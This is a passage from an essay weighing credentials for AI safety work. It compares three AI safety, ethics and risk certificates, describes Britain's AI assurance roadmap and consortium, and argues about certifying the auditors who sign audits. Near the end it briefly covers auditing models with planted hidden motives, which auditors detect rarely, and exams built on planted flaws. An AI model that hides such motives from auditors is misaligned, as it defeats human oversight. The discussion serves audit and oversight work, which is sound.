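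In Laplante and colleagues' survey, groups of software engineers with different levels of experience and from different regions mostly chose the same topics for the exam. But only 7% of those contacted replied, and people who favour licensing were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also disagreed about how much each topic should count, suggesting anywhere from 1% to 50% of the exam for software design. Engineers would also find it much harder to agree on which of two designs is better than to agree that design matters.

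Disagreement about the field's knowledge probably harmed the licence earlier. It gave ACM its main reason to oppose licensing, and a legislature would have been reluctant to make a licence compulsory when a leading computing society said no test could make software safe. It also left the exam's value uncertain. The designers had shown that its topics seemed important to practitioners, but not that people who passed wrote safer software. Even if someone had followed up all 81 candidates, the correlation between their scores and later performance would have been uncertain by about 0.22 in either direction.

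### Three certificates now on sale

The certificates now sold under the names of AI safety, ethics and risk have a larger potential market because they target managers, lawyers and security staff as well as developers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, developed one with Northeastern University and describes it in *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*. IEEE, the engineering society, offers CertifAIEd, a certification in AI ethics. PECB, which certifies people in security and risk management, describes its course and exam in *Lead AI Risk Manager*.

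| | TAISE | IEEE CertifAIEd | PECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllabus | Generative AI, its uses, ethics, governance, privacy and cloud security | Accountability, transparency, privacy, bias and IEEE's method for assessing them | Finding, assessing and managing an organisation's AI risks |
| Entry | No prerequisites | One year of using AI at work | Basic knowledge of AI and risk management; experience decides the title |
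| Exam | 60 multiple-choice questions, pass mark 80% | Exam after a course | 80 multiple-choice questions, pass mark 70% |
| Supervision | None; open book | Not stated | Remote supervisor; open book |
| Renewal | None advertised | Every three years | Every three years, with further training |

Theimer (2025), in *Introducing TAISE*, calls the exam "rigorous yet accessible". It is accessible, since candidates take it online, unsupervised and with any notes they like. The $795 price includes two attempts. Someone who can answer 75% of the questions has about a 23% chance of scoring 80% on one attempt, but about a 41% chance of doing so at least once in two. Candidates could also give the questions to a language model, which is a bigger problem. The Cloud Security Alliance could check how much this matters by asking 50 people who know nothing about the subject to take the exam with a chatbot.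 If most of them passed, the certificate would be weak evidence that its holder knows the subject.

PECB's exam is harder to cheat on. According to PECB's *Examination Guide*, candidates take the online version alone in front of a webcam, and the supervisor ends the exam if they use ChatGPT or another AI tool. But the same exam leads to four titles. Someone with no experience who passes can become a "Provisional Manager", while "Senior Lead" requires ten years of work, seven of them in AI risk management. The higher titles therefore show more experience rather than a better exam result. In Sackett and colleagues' figures for ordinary jobs, years of experience correlated at only 0.07 with performance.

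IEEE checks applicants' work experience before they take the course. The self-study course and exam together cost $1,198 for members and $1,448 for others. The certification lasts three years, and IEEE publishes a register of holders, so an employer can at least check that a certificate is real. PECB's *Why Recertification Matters* says that holders of its full certificates must collect training credits over three years and pay $120 a year. None of this shows whether holders' skills are still good. ARENA rewrote much of its course because methods become obsolete within months, so three years is a long time between checks.

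The three organisations' course pages give no evidence that people who pass do better work than people who fail or never take the exam. The Cloud Security Alliance advertises an industry award. It describes holders of its digital badge, issued through the website Credly, as having advanced knowledge, but lists the badge's level as "Foundational".

PECB says that three national or international bodies, including the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), have accredited it to certify people. This outside check on how PECB runs its exams is useful, but it doesn't show that people who pass manage risks well. The accreditation also may not cover every certificate. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists the PECB certificates it covers individually, including one in information security, so an employer should check whether the AI certificate is listed.

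None of the three certificates tests alignment research. TAISE comes closest in name. Schorr (2025), in *Why We're Launching a Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Certification Program*, defined AI safety as making systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values, which could include alignment. But *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification*, a course outline from the training company Learning Tree, shows that the course mostly covers how an organisation should choose, secure and monitor AI products. The researchers who ran the inoculation experiments might fail PECB's exam because they hadn't studied the European Union's AI Act, and someone could pass all three exams without knowing how many training runs such an experiment needs.

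This is a fault only if employers misread the certificates. A bank that wants its compliance staff to know the main regulations could reasonably pay for one. A research team would be wrong to treat "Trusted AI Safety Expert" as a sign of research ability, though the name suggests it is one.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The British government has reached a similar view of the existing certificates. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) covers AI assurance, which means measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy and telling others the result. About 12,500 people in Britain work in this field. The government wrote that the quality of existing certificates was hard to determine and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Either the government didn't count PECB's risk management certificate as assurance, or PECB got its accreditation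 later.

The government considered certifying people, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to begin with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. It also warned that certifying methods might suggest that experts agreed when they didn't. ACM had said much the same about software in 1999. This objection also applies to certifying people, since an examiner has to decide which methods a competent person should know.

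The plan partly allows for this by leaving certification until last. A group of outside organisations would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assurance work requires, and a list of the information assurers need from the companies they check. It would work on certifying or registering people only after that, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is relatively mature and gives the public an independent check. The government said setting up a regulator for the profession immediately might be premature.

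The government launched this group in 2026 as the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. It is led by BCS, a professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members, which include UKAS, the national standards and measurement bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. The consortium's first term is one year, so in December 2026 it was still working on ethics, skills and access to information. BCS's chief executive hopes the work will ultimately lead to "world-class registrations and certifications". BCS had already called for assurance professionals to register, and it could benefit if they did. ACM's council members had the same worry about engineering bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the consortium's two independent experts are well placed to ask whether each requirement protects the public.

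UKAS has also been accrediting companies that certify other organisations' AI management systems against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, but an organisation with good procedures can still release a model with a flaw that nobody found. The certificate is also little evidence of any particular auditor's ability.

### The people who sign the audit

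Engineering law suggests a way to limit who needs a credential. Knight and Leveson explain that when a state has to approve a design, only the person who authorises it needs a licence, however many others worked on it. Under a similar rule for AI, only the person who signs a safety assessment would need a credential.

Auditors and researchers have different clients. The Rice professors thought licensing unnecessary for most independent programmers partly because their clients were corporations, which could tell professionals from charlatans. An AI company hiring an alignment researcher is in the same position. A hospital that relies on an audit of a diagnostic system usually can't check the work, and the developer, who chose the auditor, may prefer one who finds little. An auditor who could lose a credential for signing a careless report would have a reason to resist that pressure. American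 states can fine professional engineers or take away their licences, whereas Britain's code of ethics will be voluntary.

Evaluators who publish their methods need a credential less. When METR left out people who failed its tasks, an outside critic could recalculate the time horizons and show how much the omission mattered. Outsiders can't check a confidential audit this way, so readers have to rely on the auditor's competence and honesty.

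The best argument against credentials for auditors is ACM's old one about false reassurance. Even a skilled auditor using Anthropic's tool for reading activations found the planted motive in at most 15% of attempts. A certificate could show that the auditor used the tool properly, but the public might take a clean report to mean that the model had no hidden motive. British assurance firms also told the UK government that companies often withhold information the firms need, which an exam can't fix. A certified auditor should therefore have to state which problems the audit could have detected and what the company refused to show.

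A strict rule could also shut out good people. The Rice professors feared that licensing would stop leading researchers from advising companies on new methods. Requiring a credential only from the person who signs would avoid most of this problem, because unlicensed specialists could still do the difficult part of the work.

An exam that asked auditors to find flaws planted in models would be easier to defend in court than a mark for research taste, but it would have to be fairly long. Suppose each model has an even chance of being flawed, and a good auditor judges 80% of them correctly. With ten models and a pass mark of eight, a guesser would pass 5% of the time and the good auditor would fail 32% of the time. With 40 models and a pass mark of 28, the guesser would pass about 1% of the time and the good auditor would fail about 4% of the time. Forty models would take a working week even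 at an hour each. The exam would still cover only the kinds of flaw that examiners know how to plant.

Someone would also have to want the exam's results, or it could end as the software engineering exam did. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisers, reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now ask for evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. An insurer could charge less when a certified auditor had checked a system. It could then compare its claims records with auditors' exam scores, and would have a financial reason to stop offering the discount if the scores didn't predict claims.
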